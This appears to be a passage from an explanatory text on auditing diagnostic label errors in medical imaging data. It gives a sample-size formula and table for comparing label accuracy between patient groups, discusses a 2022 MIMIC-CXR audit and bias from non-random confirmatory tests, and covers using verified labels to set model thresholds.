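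If label errors depend on the image, a random sample still gives the right average error rate for the group, but that average may be misleading for particular patients. Checking only the cases that a model flags finds errors efficiently but doesn't give the error rate. The approach fails if the experts repeat the original mistakes. For example, a second radiologist reading the same X-ray may miss the same faint signs.

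For an audit that compares label accuracy between two groups, a standard formula gives the approximate number of patients needed per group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct labels in the two groups, and d is the difference between them. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Correct labels in the two groups | Patients per group |
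|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 140 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 |
| 70% and 60% | 350 |
| 90% and 80%, but the experts are wrong about 10% of patients at random | 420 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 |

Detecting a ten-point difference takes roughly 200 patients per group with independently confirmed diagnoses if most labels are right, and about 350 if many are wrong. An audit that checks recorded positives and negatives separately needs that many of each in every group, or about 800 patients for two groups at the lower figure. Several images of one patient count only once because they are not independent evidence.

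In the 2022 audit of MIMIC-CXR reports, over a third of the labels were wrong. The audit was large enough to detect a ten-point difference between two ethnic groups, with about 400 reports in each. But it had only about 200 reports for each combination of sex and ethnicity, which gave it only a 55% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two combinations.

Auditors can also start with patients whose disease another test has confirmed and count how many have a negative X-ray label. This measures e directly, and 200 patients per group would be enough to distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 20% miss rate. However, doctors don't order CT scans or biopsies at random. If patients in one group get these tests only when they are very ill, their disease will be easier to see on an X-ray, and the audit will underestimate how often doctors miss disease in that group.

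A few hundred correct labels are too few to train most networks, but they are useful for testing a network and setting its threshold. In the mammogram experiment, a threshold set on correct labels undid most of the damage from wrong labels in the Hologic images. With 200 confirmed sick patients in a group, a measured TPR of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.
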